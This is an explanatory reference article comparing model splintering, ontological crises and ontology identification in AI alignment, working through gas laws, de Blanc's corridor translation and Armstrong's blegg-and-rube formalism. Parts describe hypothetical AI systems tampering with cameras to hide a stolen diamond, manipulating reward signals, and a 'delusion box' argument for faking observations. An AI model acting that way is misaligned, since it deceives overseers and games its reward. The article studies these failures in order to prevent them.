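# Model splintering, ontological crises and ontology identification compared

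## Three descriptions of concepts that stop fitting the world

Ontological crisis, model splintering and ontology identification are three terms from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Each names a difficulty that arises when someone states a goal or a question in one set of concepts and a machine works with another. The concept of "one litre of gas" is a simple example. Under the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, four quantities fully describe a gas: its pressure p, its volume V, its temperature T and the amount n of it in moles (R is a constant). The law treats two vessels with the same four values as being in the same situation. Van der Waals' equation, (p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, adds two numbers that differ from gas to gas, where a reflects how strongly the molecules attract each other and b reflects the room they take up. It therefore distinguishes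 a litre of nitrogen from a litre of carbon dioxide, which the ideal gas law does not.

At everyday pressures the difference is tiny, but it grows as the gas gets denser. For one mole in a litre at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for any gas. Van der Waals' equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide (this reference's own calculation, with textbook values for a and b). A description in the new model is easy to translate into the old one by leaving out which gas is in the vessel. The reverse is harder, because the old description lacks the information needed to identify one of the new situations.

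Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who posed one of the three problems, extends the series in a set of slides, following the van der Waals model with a model of bouncing atoms and then a quantum one. The bouncing-atom model raises a different kind of problem, because it contains positions and velocities but has no entry for "gas" or "pressure". Someone has to work out which arrangements of atoms amount to a litre of gas before asking what kind of gas it is.

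### The basic terms

A *world model* is the set of things, properties and laws that an agent uses to predict what will happen, where an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. Much of this literature uses the word *ontology* for a world model. A *feature* is one of the properties in the model, such as the pressure in a room or the colour of an object. A *utility function* gives every state of the world a number for how good it is. A *reward function* has a similar role in machine learning, where training pushes a system towards behaviour that collects more reward. The two differ in ways that don't matter here. Both take a description of a situation and return a number, and the description has to use the terms of some world model.

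Suppose an engineer who knows only the ideal gas law writes a reward function that gives a machine one point for every tank full of gas. All the tanks so far have held air. Later the machine acquires a model that distinguishes between gases, and it comes across a cylinder of pure nitrogen. "Any gas counts" and "only breathable gas counts" would have given the same rewards until now, but they give different rewards for the cylinder. If the tanks are for divers, using the wrong rule can kill someone, and the engineer's formula doesn't specify which one she meant.

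Machine learning has an older term for part of this. An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the system's training data. A classifier trained only on photographs of black cats and white dogs may end up sorting animals by colour, and a white cat is out of distribution for it. The classifier's world model, however, still has the same pixels and the same two labels. Since a system can meet something new without acquiring a new model, it is fair to ask whether one idea should cover both. Daniel Filan asked Armstrong roughly this in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of Filan's interview podcast AXRP. He wanted to know whether the idea covers only discoveries about how the world works, or also a trip to an unfamiliar place where the usual laws of physics hold. Armstrong answered that all of these lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end,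 and that his formalism can capture even the smallest changes.

That answer is persuasive about what to do once a concept has failed, since the machine faces the same ambiguity either way, but less so about prevention. Designers monitor a system's environment or filter its inputs to keep it from going out of distribution, whereas they have to constrain the learning process to keep it from revising its model in a harmful way.

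### Three problems

The ontological crisis is the oldest of the three. Peter de Blanc described it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), after discussing the ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009. The paper's motivating example is a hypothetical agent with a classical physics ontology. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. Then a quantum ontology replaces the classical one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new ontology, which may not refer to them at all, so the agent can no longer apply its utility function. It cannot plan towards its goal until something translates the goal into the new ontology. The paper tries out a way of translating goals between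 two known models.

De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining the agent's goal only in terms of its sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same however much the rest of the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, takes this approach by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, produced by an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. An ontology that never changes would also avoid the crisis, but it would leave the agent weak.

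Armstrong posed the problem of *model splintering* in 2020, in a post whose title describes moving from one imperfect model to another. His *Generalised models* lists that post as the first of five on the mathematics of such transitions. In his view, a whole class of AI safety proposals had gone wrong in the same way. Somebody states a good idea in terms of one model, but when the AI or its designers move to a different model, the idea becomes ill-defined or wrong. For example, attainable utility preservation is a proposal for limiting an AI's power and side effects by preserving a quantity with an exact formal definition. That quantity tracks power and side effects well in typical situations but stops tracking them in more general ones, even though its definition stays the same.

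Splintering happens when features or concepts that were valid in one world model break down in the move to another. It also happens outside computing. "Honour" was once a single clear idea that covered personal integrity, reputation, chastity and the privileges of rank, and it now looks like a bundle of separate things. When a splintered concept makes a goal or reward function ambiguous or invalid, this is called *value splintering*. The hoped-for remedy is *concept extrapolation*, or extending the concept into the new model, either in the one evident way or by choosing among several. Armstrong's formalism allows a goal to have several possible extensions.

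The third problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a high-security building, the SmartVault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. In some of these sequences, the diamond is gone and a fake is in its place, or somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the footage shows a diamond safe on its pedestal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has in cases like this one. ARC argues that this is hard because it requires finding a human concept inside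 the AI's model.

The three problems partly overlap. Suppose a system earns more reward as a worldwide network of detectors reports less carbon dioxide, and it tampers with the reward signal. One can call this splintering, since "measured carbon dioxide" and "carbon dioxide" matched in every earlier case and now differ. One can also call it a failure to elicit what the system represents about the real atmosphere. This kind of manipulation is why de Blanc avoided goals defined by sensory input.

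### Two uses of "ontology identification"

The phrase "ontology identification" is older than ARC's report, and it first applied to goals. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site with material on AI alignment, discusses how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, because a diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but the programmer could still fail in two ways. She might not know what carbon ultimately consists of, so that a later discovery in physics undermines her definition. Or she might know what a diamond is but not where to look for one in the agent's model. Ontology identification in this sense succeeds when the agent pursues the intended goal in the real world.

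ARC's report uses the same phrase, "ontology identification", for a problem about answering questions. Somebody asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and a component trained to answer such questions has to use the inner workings of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues reserve the phrase for the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one, and the main challenge is to work out the correspondence. They say that they mean roughly what earlier writers meant, give researchers at MIRI substantial credit, and call de Blanc's paper the first write-up of the problem that they know of. But they focus on straightforward cases such as sensor tampering, whereas earlier discussions often focused on edge cases and on actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. They considered titling the report "narrow ontology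 identification" but decided against it, partly because this difference in focus seemed large enough to justify a new term.

The difference is probably larger than "roughly" suggests. A person questioning a model can stick to clear questions. A goal has to assign a score to every state of the world that the agent might bring about, and an agent that searches hard for high scores is likely to find states nobody had thought of. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that truthful answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to build an acceptable utility function. If they are right, a solution for questions would provide much of a solution for goals.

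They write that Armstrong's problem, model splintering, takes as given a partial translation between the two models, which would already solve the narrow problem they care about. They call splintering "in some sense" the "other half" of ontology identification, the half they set aside. In the gas example, the first half is finding the litre of gas among the positions and velocities of bouncing atoms. The second is deciding whether nitrogen counts as what the engineer meant by gas, which she can hardly begin to do while she is unable to find any gas in the model. If this division is right, a method for either half might not help with the other.

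### Five questions

We can check this by asking the same five questions about each of eight cases from this literature. Some are thought experiments, and others are experiments on trained systems.

1. Whose model changes? A machine may learn something that its designers already knew, or something that nobody knew. People's own concepts can come apart as well, as honour did, and then more feedback from them will not settle what they want, because they have yet to decide. It is also possible that no model changes and two parties have held different ones from the start.

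2. Can anyone inspect both models? With the two gas laws written side by side, a student can match the terms by eye. De Blanc points out that a programmer who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the ontology she is working on. She normally will if she designed it, and she may well not if the agent learned it from experience.

3. How do the two models relate? The new one may be a *refinement* of the old, which in Armstrong's usage means that it covers everything the old one covered and is better by some stated criterion. Van der Waals' equation refines the ideal gas law in this sense. It may instead be a replacement in which the old objects do not appear. Or the relation may be unknown, and then working it out is part of the problem.

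4. Is there a right answer about how the concept extends? On AXRP Armstrong said that sometimes there is a clear extrapolation, sometimes there are several routes, and sometimes there is a mix of the two. Whether a given swarm of atoms makes up a litre of gas is something physicists can settle among themselves. Whether a cylinder of nitrogen is a full tank depends on what the tank is for.

5. What counts as success? One method aims to produce a complete utility function on the new model, another a true answer to a question. A third may only need to notice that a concept has split, so that the machine can stop and ask. The standard of proof varies too. A sensible result on one small example is enough for some purposes, while other researchers reject a method as soon as a critic can describe a single plausible case in which it fails.

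## The corridor with a fifth square: translating a goal between two known models

In the simplest case, somebody can write out both world models in full. De Blanc gives the example of an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is four squares in a row, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five squares. Its utility function assigns a value to each of the four old squares but to none of the squares in the new model.

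### Two corridors as tables of probabilities

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent outputs a *motor symbol* (its action), and the model enters a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a *sensor symbol*, whose probabilities depend only on the current state. In the corridor, the states are the squares and the motor symbols are "left" and "right". An agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. The sensor symbols are "left end", "right end" and "neither", so all the squares in between look the same.

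Each model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A. Each column of Tˣ corresponds to a starting square and lists the probabilities of ending up on each square. Each column of A lists the probabilities of the three sensor symbols on one square. The old model (subscript 0) has four squares and the new model (subscript 1) has five, so T₀ˣ is 4 × 4, T₁ˣ is 5 × 5, A₀ is 3 × 4, and A₁ is 3 × 5.

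The two models make conflicting predictions. An agent that starts at the left end and keeps walking right should get the "right end" symbol after three steps in the old model and after four in the new one.

### The map from new squares to old

De Blanc proposes finding a *translation map* φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The map goes from new to old because the agent needs a score for each new square and can get one by looking up the old squares that correspond to it. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". In matrix terms, U is a row of four numbers and φ is a four-by-five matrix. Their product is a row of five numbers, each an average of the old scores weighted by φ's probabilities.

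De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do that. De Blanc concedes that the second requirement may seem irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to swap a model for an identical one. The third matters because both models describe the same reality, so they ought to resemble each other.

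To quantify "nearly", he adds a second map from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, which here means that each model should be able to stand in for the other. If φ translates a new square into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In other words, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about sensor symbols.

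De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two agree and infinite when q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. He treats each model's own predictions as true and the translated ones as approximations, and adds up the divergences of all the columns.

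His printed formula has a slip in the sensor terms. It compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ, but φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so the multiplication is impossible. The other sensor term has the same fault. The paper's prose asks for A₀φ to be close to A₁ and for A₁φ⁻¹ to be close to A₀, and those products do have the right dimensions. With that correction, which is this reference's own, the two maps should minimise

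Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

### What the search found

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, in which a program starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere, and his program found several. The best of ten runs gave the following φ, in which each column shows how one new square translates into old ones.

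| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal "stand at the right end" stays the same in the new model. It scores the four old squares 0, 0, 0, 1, and multiplying by φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 for the five new ones. De Blanc says this matches intuition. The only other answer he finds even faintly plausible is that the agent should stop one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

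φ splits the middle square evenly because the two models must simulate each other. Suppose φ sent the middle square wholly to old square 2, and φ⁻¹ remained the one the program found. A step left from old square 2 leads to the old left end, which φ⁻¹ translates with certainty as the new left end. But in the new corridor, a step left from the middle leads to square 2. The translated prediction would give this outcome probability zero, so the divergence would be infinite. Sending the middle square wholly to old square 3 fails in the same way for a step right.

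Splitting it avoids the infinite penalty but still gives poor predictions. For a step right from the middle, the translated prediction gives 36% probability to the correct square, 50% to the right end and 14% to staying put (this reference's own calculation from the printed matrices). De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This overstates the recovery for the middle square, because four states cannot keep five squares distinct. By his figures, the middle square comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and as one of its neighbours with probability 0.715.

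### A goal on the third square

The right end is an easy goal to translate because a sensor symbol identifies it in both models, but an interior square has no such marker. Suppose the agent's goal were "stand on the third square", with scores 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying by the same φ gives 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0, where 0.496 is the score of the new middle square (this reference's own calculation, like the others in this part).

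In the old corridor, the third square was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, those are different squares. The translated goal assigns 1 to the square next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left, which is now the middle. For the goal "second square", φ likewise assigns 1 to the second square and 0.503 to the middle. In effect, it counts from the nearer end. This rule follows from how well the squares predict one another's movements. Nobody chose it, and nothing in the original goal supports it over counting from the left.

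The 0.496 also changes meaning, from a probability in φ to a score in the new utility function. An agent on the middle square knows where it is. The open question is what "third square" should mean, but the calculation treats this as uncertainty about which of two places the agent is in.

The agent can only move left or right, so it cannot stand still except against a wall. Its best plan under the translated goal is to pace between the middle and fourth squares, for an average of 0.748 per step. This happens to suit both readings, because such an agent can never spend more than half its time on any one interior square. If it could stand still and φ were unchanged, it would wait on the fourth square forever, and a designer who had meant the third from the left would get nothing.

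The method turns an ambiguous goal into a definite one without indicating that the goal was ambiguous. The same thing could happen with the coloured, shaped objects known as bleggs and rubes, where a goal can also be extended in more than one way.

### Objections to building the map

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it covers only one class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's sensors and motors never change, because the shared symbols link the two models. De Blanc leaves replaced sensors and motors to later work, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

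A May 2011 forum thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* drew two complaints. In one, a commenter agreed that the problem was important but called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical questions. The third-square goal partly supports this, since hill-climbing cannot reveal which square the designer meant. De Blanc wrote that he wanted to open the subject rather than settle it.

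Another commenter asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical, and whether an AI using it might behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The asymmetry is defensible because one side of each comparison is a prediction and the other is what the prediction should have been. The worry about repeated changes is better founded. If the agent goes back to the four-square model and translates its already translated goal with φ⁻¹, "third square" returns as 0.856 for the third square and 0.134 for the second, and each further round trip blurs it more (this reference's own reading of the printed product φφ⁻¹). An agent can avoid this drift by always translating from the original goal. De Blanc's suggestion for practical use would do so, since the programmer specifies a utility function on one ontology and a program translates it to all the others before anyone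 turns the agent on, but it requires the programmer to know the whole family of possible ontologies in advance.

Another objection is that φ may not need constructing, because evidence strong enough to overturn a world model usually shows how the old model relates to the new one. Special relativity, for example, put an upper limit on velocities and also gave rules for combining them. Likewise, a robot that finds a fifth square also learns where it is. If the robot had overlooked a square next to the right wall, its old third square is still the third from the left. De Blanc's first requirement allows φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so it rules out using how the robot found the square, which seems a real loss in the corridor case.

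Composing U and φ can also cause problems even when φ is correct. Suppose each of the four squares contains ten small positions, and the agent's score rises with every square it moves to the right. If φ sends each position to the square that contains it, the new utility function is a staircase. The agent gains nothing from nine steps and then a whole point on the tenth, and once it reaches the last square it has no reason to continue to the wall. A smooth slope would probably be closer to what the designer wanted.

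One proposed repair starts with a prior over utility functions, which specifies in advance how plausible each candidate goal is. The agent then picks the most plausible candidate whose average over the positions within each old square equals that square's old score. The prior can favour goals that are smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute. This method produces a slope, but the designer now has to supply the prior as well as the original goal. And if a robot that is cautious about one resource discovers another, smoothness and simplicity don't determine how cautious it should be about the new one.

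A defender of the method can reply that φ is probabilistic, so U∘φ is already an average and need not jump. Under De Blanc's matrix, for example, a goal that scores the four old squares 0, 1, 2, 3 scores the five new ones 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3, whereas an even slope would be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3 (this reference's own calculation). The smoothing is partial and occurs only where φ is uncertain.

### Goals defined on percepts

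All these difficulties come from defining the goal on states of a model that may change. The alternative, which de Blanc rejects, is to define it on *percepts*, the agent's sensory inputs. This would work well for the original corridor goal, because "receive the 'right end' symbol" needs no translation when the fifth square appears.

The third square is harder to specify, because interior squares all produce the same symbol. A designer would have to define the goal by a history, such as "two steps right after the 'left end' symbol" or "one step left after the 'right end' symbol". Both lead to the third square in the old corridor, but in the new one the first leads to the middle square and the second to the fourth. Either definition stays well defined whatever the agent learns, so there is no crisis in de Blanc's sense, but the designer has picked one of two readings without knowing there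 was a choice.

De Blanc worried that percept goals could lead an agent to manipulate its reward signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the danger more precise with a "delusion box", a device through which an agent can alter its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument for an agent that maximises an observed reward of at most 1. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, since the agent can feed itself the maximum reward. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent can earn without the box and is below 1. As the agent explores and P approaches 1, using the box becomes the better choice. With r = 0.9, these bounds guarantee this once P exceeds about 91% (this reference's own calculation).

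Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's internal states. In one of his two examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value for four time steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores a point whenever it guesses the next value correctly. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes them, it loses track of the variable and its average drops to 0.5. It therefore does not fake its observations, because its score depends on the variable and not on what it sees. Hibbard gives no general proof, and he notes that in a fully deterministic world an agent with an accurate model would no longer place any extra value on observing.

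This brings back the original difficulty in another form. The designer cannot point to states of a model that the agent has yet to learn, so she writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent searches its model for a structure that fits. Hibbard admits that the search may find nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. He expects designers of machines for the physical world to know enough to avoid this. His expectation is plausible for John Smith but less so for concepts that physics might revise.

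Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, takes a position between the two. The agent never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by some experiment, which may take significant time or resources. Because the reward is not a function of the agent's observation history, the agent has no simple motive to fake observations. Kosoy cites de Blanc's translation problem as one that her set-up avoids. Someone still has to specify the reward, so the question of what the designer meant still comes up, but earlier.

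### Later formal work on translation

The problem was still open eight years after de Blanc's paper. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats ontological crises as a special case of a broader problem: an agent needs models at several levels of detail, and these models do not fit together perfectly and may contradict one another.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask how to learn what a person wants from their feedback when the person misjudges what an AI has done. They represent the person's ontology as a function λ that gives every possible course of events a list of feature strengths. The person's values are a list of weights R, one per feature, and the value of a course of events is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. The AI has its own features, given by another function λ̂. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix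 Ψ that turns the AI's features into the person's exactly, so that Ψλ̂ = λ for every course of events.

If such a Ψ exists, the person's values carry over without loss. The weights on the AI's features are RΨ, the old values multiplied by a map from new terms to old. This is de Blanc's Uφ in another setting (the comparison is this reference's own). Lang and Forré add a result about learning those weights when nobody knows Ψ. If Ψ also turns the AI's model of what the person believes into what she does believe, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the AI's model, then any weights that fit the feedback give the right value to every course of events.

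In one example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings are ambiguous because she never knowingly rated a vulnerability, so they are consistent even with a value function that rewards vulnerabilities. If she also rates a fifth block and spots a vulnerability in it, her ratings determine all her weights, provided the learner knows what she believed about each block. This holds even though she still misjudges the earlier block.

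Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theory to future work, and they call getting an AI's features to reproduce a person's mistaken beliefs the most speculative part of their practical proposal. The theory is also limited for ontological crises, because its λ assigns the person's features a definite strength in every possible course of events, whether or not she could work it out. For the corridor, somebody would already have to have decided how far the new middle square counts as "the third square". The theory gives conditions under which a machine can recover settled values in its own terms, but it doesn't cover values that a new model has unsettled.

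### The five questions

In the corridor example, the agent's own model changes, and the programmer can inspect every entry in both versions. Few real cases will be this transparent. The new model corrects the old one more than it refines it, because the two models have different numbers of steps between the walls, and the fifth square does not describe the other four in finer detail.

The goal of reaching the right end of the corridor has one right translation, or very nearly, but the goal of reaching the third square has at least two defensible ones, and we cannot choose between them from the structure of the models alone. De Blanc wants a complete utility function on the new model, and he tests whether it agrees with intuition on one small example. The method works by that standard. It was not designed to detect that a goal has become ambiguous, and an agent using it would have no reason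 to stop and ask.

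## Bleggs and rubes: a goal with several possible extensions

In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same square, so the designer had no reason to say which she meant. Armstrong's work on model splintering is about goals like this, whose possible definitions agree in the original setting. His standard example uses two kinds of object invented by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow in the dark and have palladium inside. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow and have vanadium inside. A worker can sort them by colour, shape, texture or glow, and every object ends up in the same bin whichever she uses. This is no longer true if she has to sort a red cube covered in fur, which has the colour and shape of a rube but the texture of a blegg.

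### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is roughly valid. Q is a probability distribution over those environments and gives the model's predictions. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂. For Newtonian mechanics, F contains features such as mass, velocity and distance, and E contains only environments where relativistic and quantum effects make little difference.

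The definition is deliberately loose because Armstrong wants one notation for almost every kind of model. De Blanc's models advance in time steps, whereas the gas laws relate quantities at a single moment, but in both, knowing some facts limits what others can be. The features' labels carry no meaning by themselves. Temperature and frequency, for instance, have the same set of possible values, the positive numbers. Much of the difference between them comes from Q, which, for example, relates temperature to pressure and volume according to the gas laws.

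A new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it meets two conditions. First, there is a map q from some part E*₀ of the new environments onto all of the old ones, so that every old environment has at least one new counterpart and possibly many. Second, the new model's predictions about the old environments are at least as good as the old model's, by some criterion such as accuracy or simplicity. To get those predictions, we replace each set of old environments with everything that q sends into it:

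Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)).

In the gas example, q discards the information about which gas is in the vessel, and Q*₀ is van der Waals' equation averaged over the gases that occur.

Let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀. R* must agree with R wherever the old model applied, and it can take any value elsewhere. Like de Blanc's φ, the map q runs from new to old, but φ must be defined for every new state, while q may leave some, such as the furred red cube, without an old counterpart.

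### Counting red objects

Suppose the old model has two features, "red" and "smooth", and Q predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The reward function counts red objects. The refined model adds "cube" and "dark" (for objects that do not glow). Write R_red for the function that counts red objects in the new model, R_smooth for the one that counts smooth objects, and so on. Then every function of the form

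αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is a refactoring of the original reward. An ordinary rube has all four features and scores 1, and an ordinary blegg has none and scores 0. The weights can be negative, as in the last row of this table, which is one of Armstrong's examples of what an AI might learn from ordinary rubes and bleggs (the scores are this reference's own arithmetic).

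| Reward function | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Red furred dark cube | Blue smooth dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Count smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter of each | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The red furred cube scores 1 − β, which can be any number. Under the last function, an agent could double its reward by painting rubes blue. Armstrong points out that the wrong sign on "red" does no harm if the AI can see only an object's colour. The AI can infer from Q that a red object is probably a smooth dark cube, so it still treats the object as a rube. This works while the features occur together, but it doesn't help when the AI can see both an object's colour and its texture.

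Adding features does not always splinter the reward. If the factory only ever handles ordinary rubes and bleggs, all these functions agree on every object that has a non-zero probability. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives an example in which a feature splinters first and the reward only later. An AI earns reward when people click a button to say they were happy with an interaction. Later it starts to track smiles, and finds in its old data that the people who smiled were almost always the ones who clicked. The reward might now depend on either, but this makes no practical difference as long as whatever raises one raises the other. The reward splinters once smiling people leave without clicking and bored people click at random.

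A reward can splinter even when no correlation breaks. In another of that post's examples, an AI works as both a police officer and a social worker. In its training data, it earns reward for making people happy in some cases and for enforcing the law in others. No case involves both, so the data don't show how to weigh them when they conflict. The post adds that learning more can also repair a split. The AI might find that its programmers approve of both, and treat their approval as the more general reward.

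### Exceptions that fit the data

Armstrong shows that it is far too strict to define splintering as any disagreement between two refactorings of a reward function in a new model. Suppose a factory has a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one additional object. If that object is a red furred cube, "count red" and "count smooth" disagree about it, as they should. But if it is an ordinary rube containing palladium, "count red objects, except for this one" still disagrees with "count red", and it is also a refactoring because it agrees with the old reward everywhere the old model applied. By the strict definition, the reward therefore splinters when one more ordinary rube arrives, or when the same objects stay on the belt for a few more seconds.

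This is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". We ignore the grue hypothesis, but the observations do not rule it out.

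Armstrong's solution is to consider only *natural* refactorings, which approximately match the old reward where the old model applied and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward function when two natural refactorings differ by more than we will accept. He admits that the definition is full of "weaselly terms", and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of setting a sharp cutoff.

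*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes such a measure. Each candidate reward function r gets the weight f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from the original reward on the labelled data and c is its complexity. "Count red objects, except for this one" fits perfectly but pays for its exception in c. If m(r) is the highest expected value of r that the AI could achieve by maximising r, the degree of splintering is

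Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r),

which is what the AI loses by having to maximise the weighted mixture of candidates with one policy. Suppose "count red" and "count smooth" each have weight ½ and the AI may fetch one object from a store. If the store holds an ordinary rube, the measure is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, since the rube satisfies both. If only a red furred cube and a blue smooth one remain, the best mixed score is ½ and the measure is 0.5 (this reference's own example). So it registers a split only when the AI cannot satisfy all the candidates at once, which seems right for deciding when to stop and ask.

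This approach relies heavily on simplicity, which depends on the vocabulary. In Armstrong's example, an AI might gain a feature for the temperature itself or one for how far the temperature is from normal, and the choice between them matters a great deal. Goodman observed that for someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (the reverse of grue, blue before the date and green after), "green" is the complicated word that mentions a date. Whether a refactoring is natural therefore depends on F*, and if the AI has learned odd features, odd extensions will be simple in terms of those features.

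Sometimes the designer wants an exception. One commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, although "sort everything except these" looks just like the exceptions the definition is meant to exclude. A preference for simple extensions will lead the robot to sort them too, unless its features include "in a display case", which makes the exception simple to state.

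Naturalness can also be lost over a series of steps, even if each step is natural. Suppose all the red objects in a training environment are cubes. An agent that perceives only colour moves to the wider world and keeps counting red objects, the only natural extension of its goal. It then learns to perceive shape, and the natural extension is still to count red objects. But if it had moved directly from the training environment to the wider world with both features, it would have found two natural extensions, counting red objects and counting cubes. Armstrong concludes that an AI should compare each new model with a model of the training environment rather than with the previous refactoring. The same remedy applies to the drift in the corridor example, where repeated translation blurred the goal.

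This comparison can reveal splits along features that nobody noticed during training. Suppose the AI learns about palladium and vanadium only after it starts work, and finds that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. If it can look back and see that every rube in training contained palladium, it can recognise that its reward may have been about the metal. If nobody opened the training rubes and they are gone, the AI can only guess what was in them.

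### The lengthening blockchain

On AXRP, Filan used the grue problem to pose a challenge, asking whether models are splintering all the time. On almost every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of transactions in that currency, is longer than it has ever been. When the next block arrives, any concept could extend in the normal way, or it could flip.

Armstrong said yes. The set of possible extrapolations is huge and always growing, but the set of useful and acceptable ones is not, and he needs only one of those. When candidates differ, an AI can usually take a conservative mixture of them. People have diminishing returns for most things they want, so a compromise between, say, more liberty and less pain will be quite good by almost anyone's standards.

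Filan answered with the example of his bank balance. One extrapolation is that he always wants it to be high. Another is that he wants it to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Past that length, nothing counts as good under both extrapolations, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong conceded that conservative mixing is a placeholder and does not really work for directly opposed values. But he asked what evidence there was for the switch from high to low. If nothing relevant has changed except the length of the blockchain, we should ignore the switch, as we ignore grue-like hypotheses in science.

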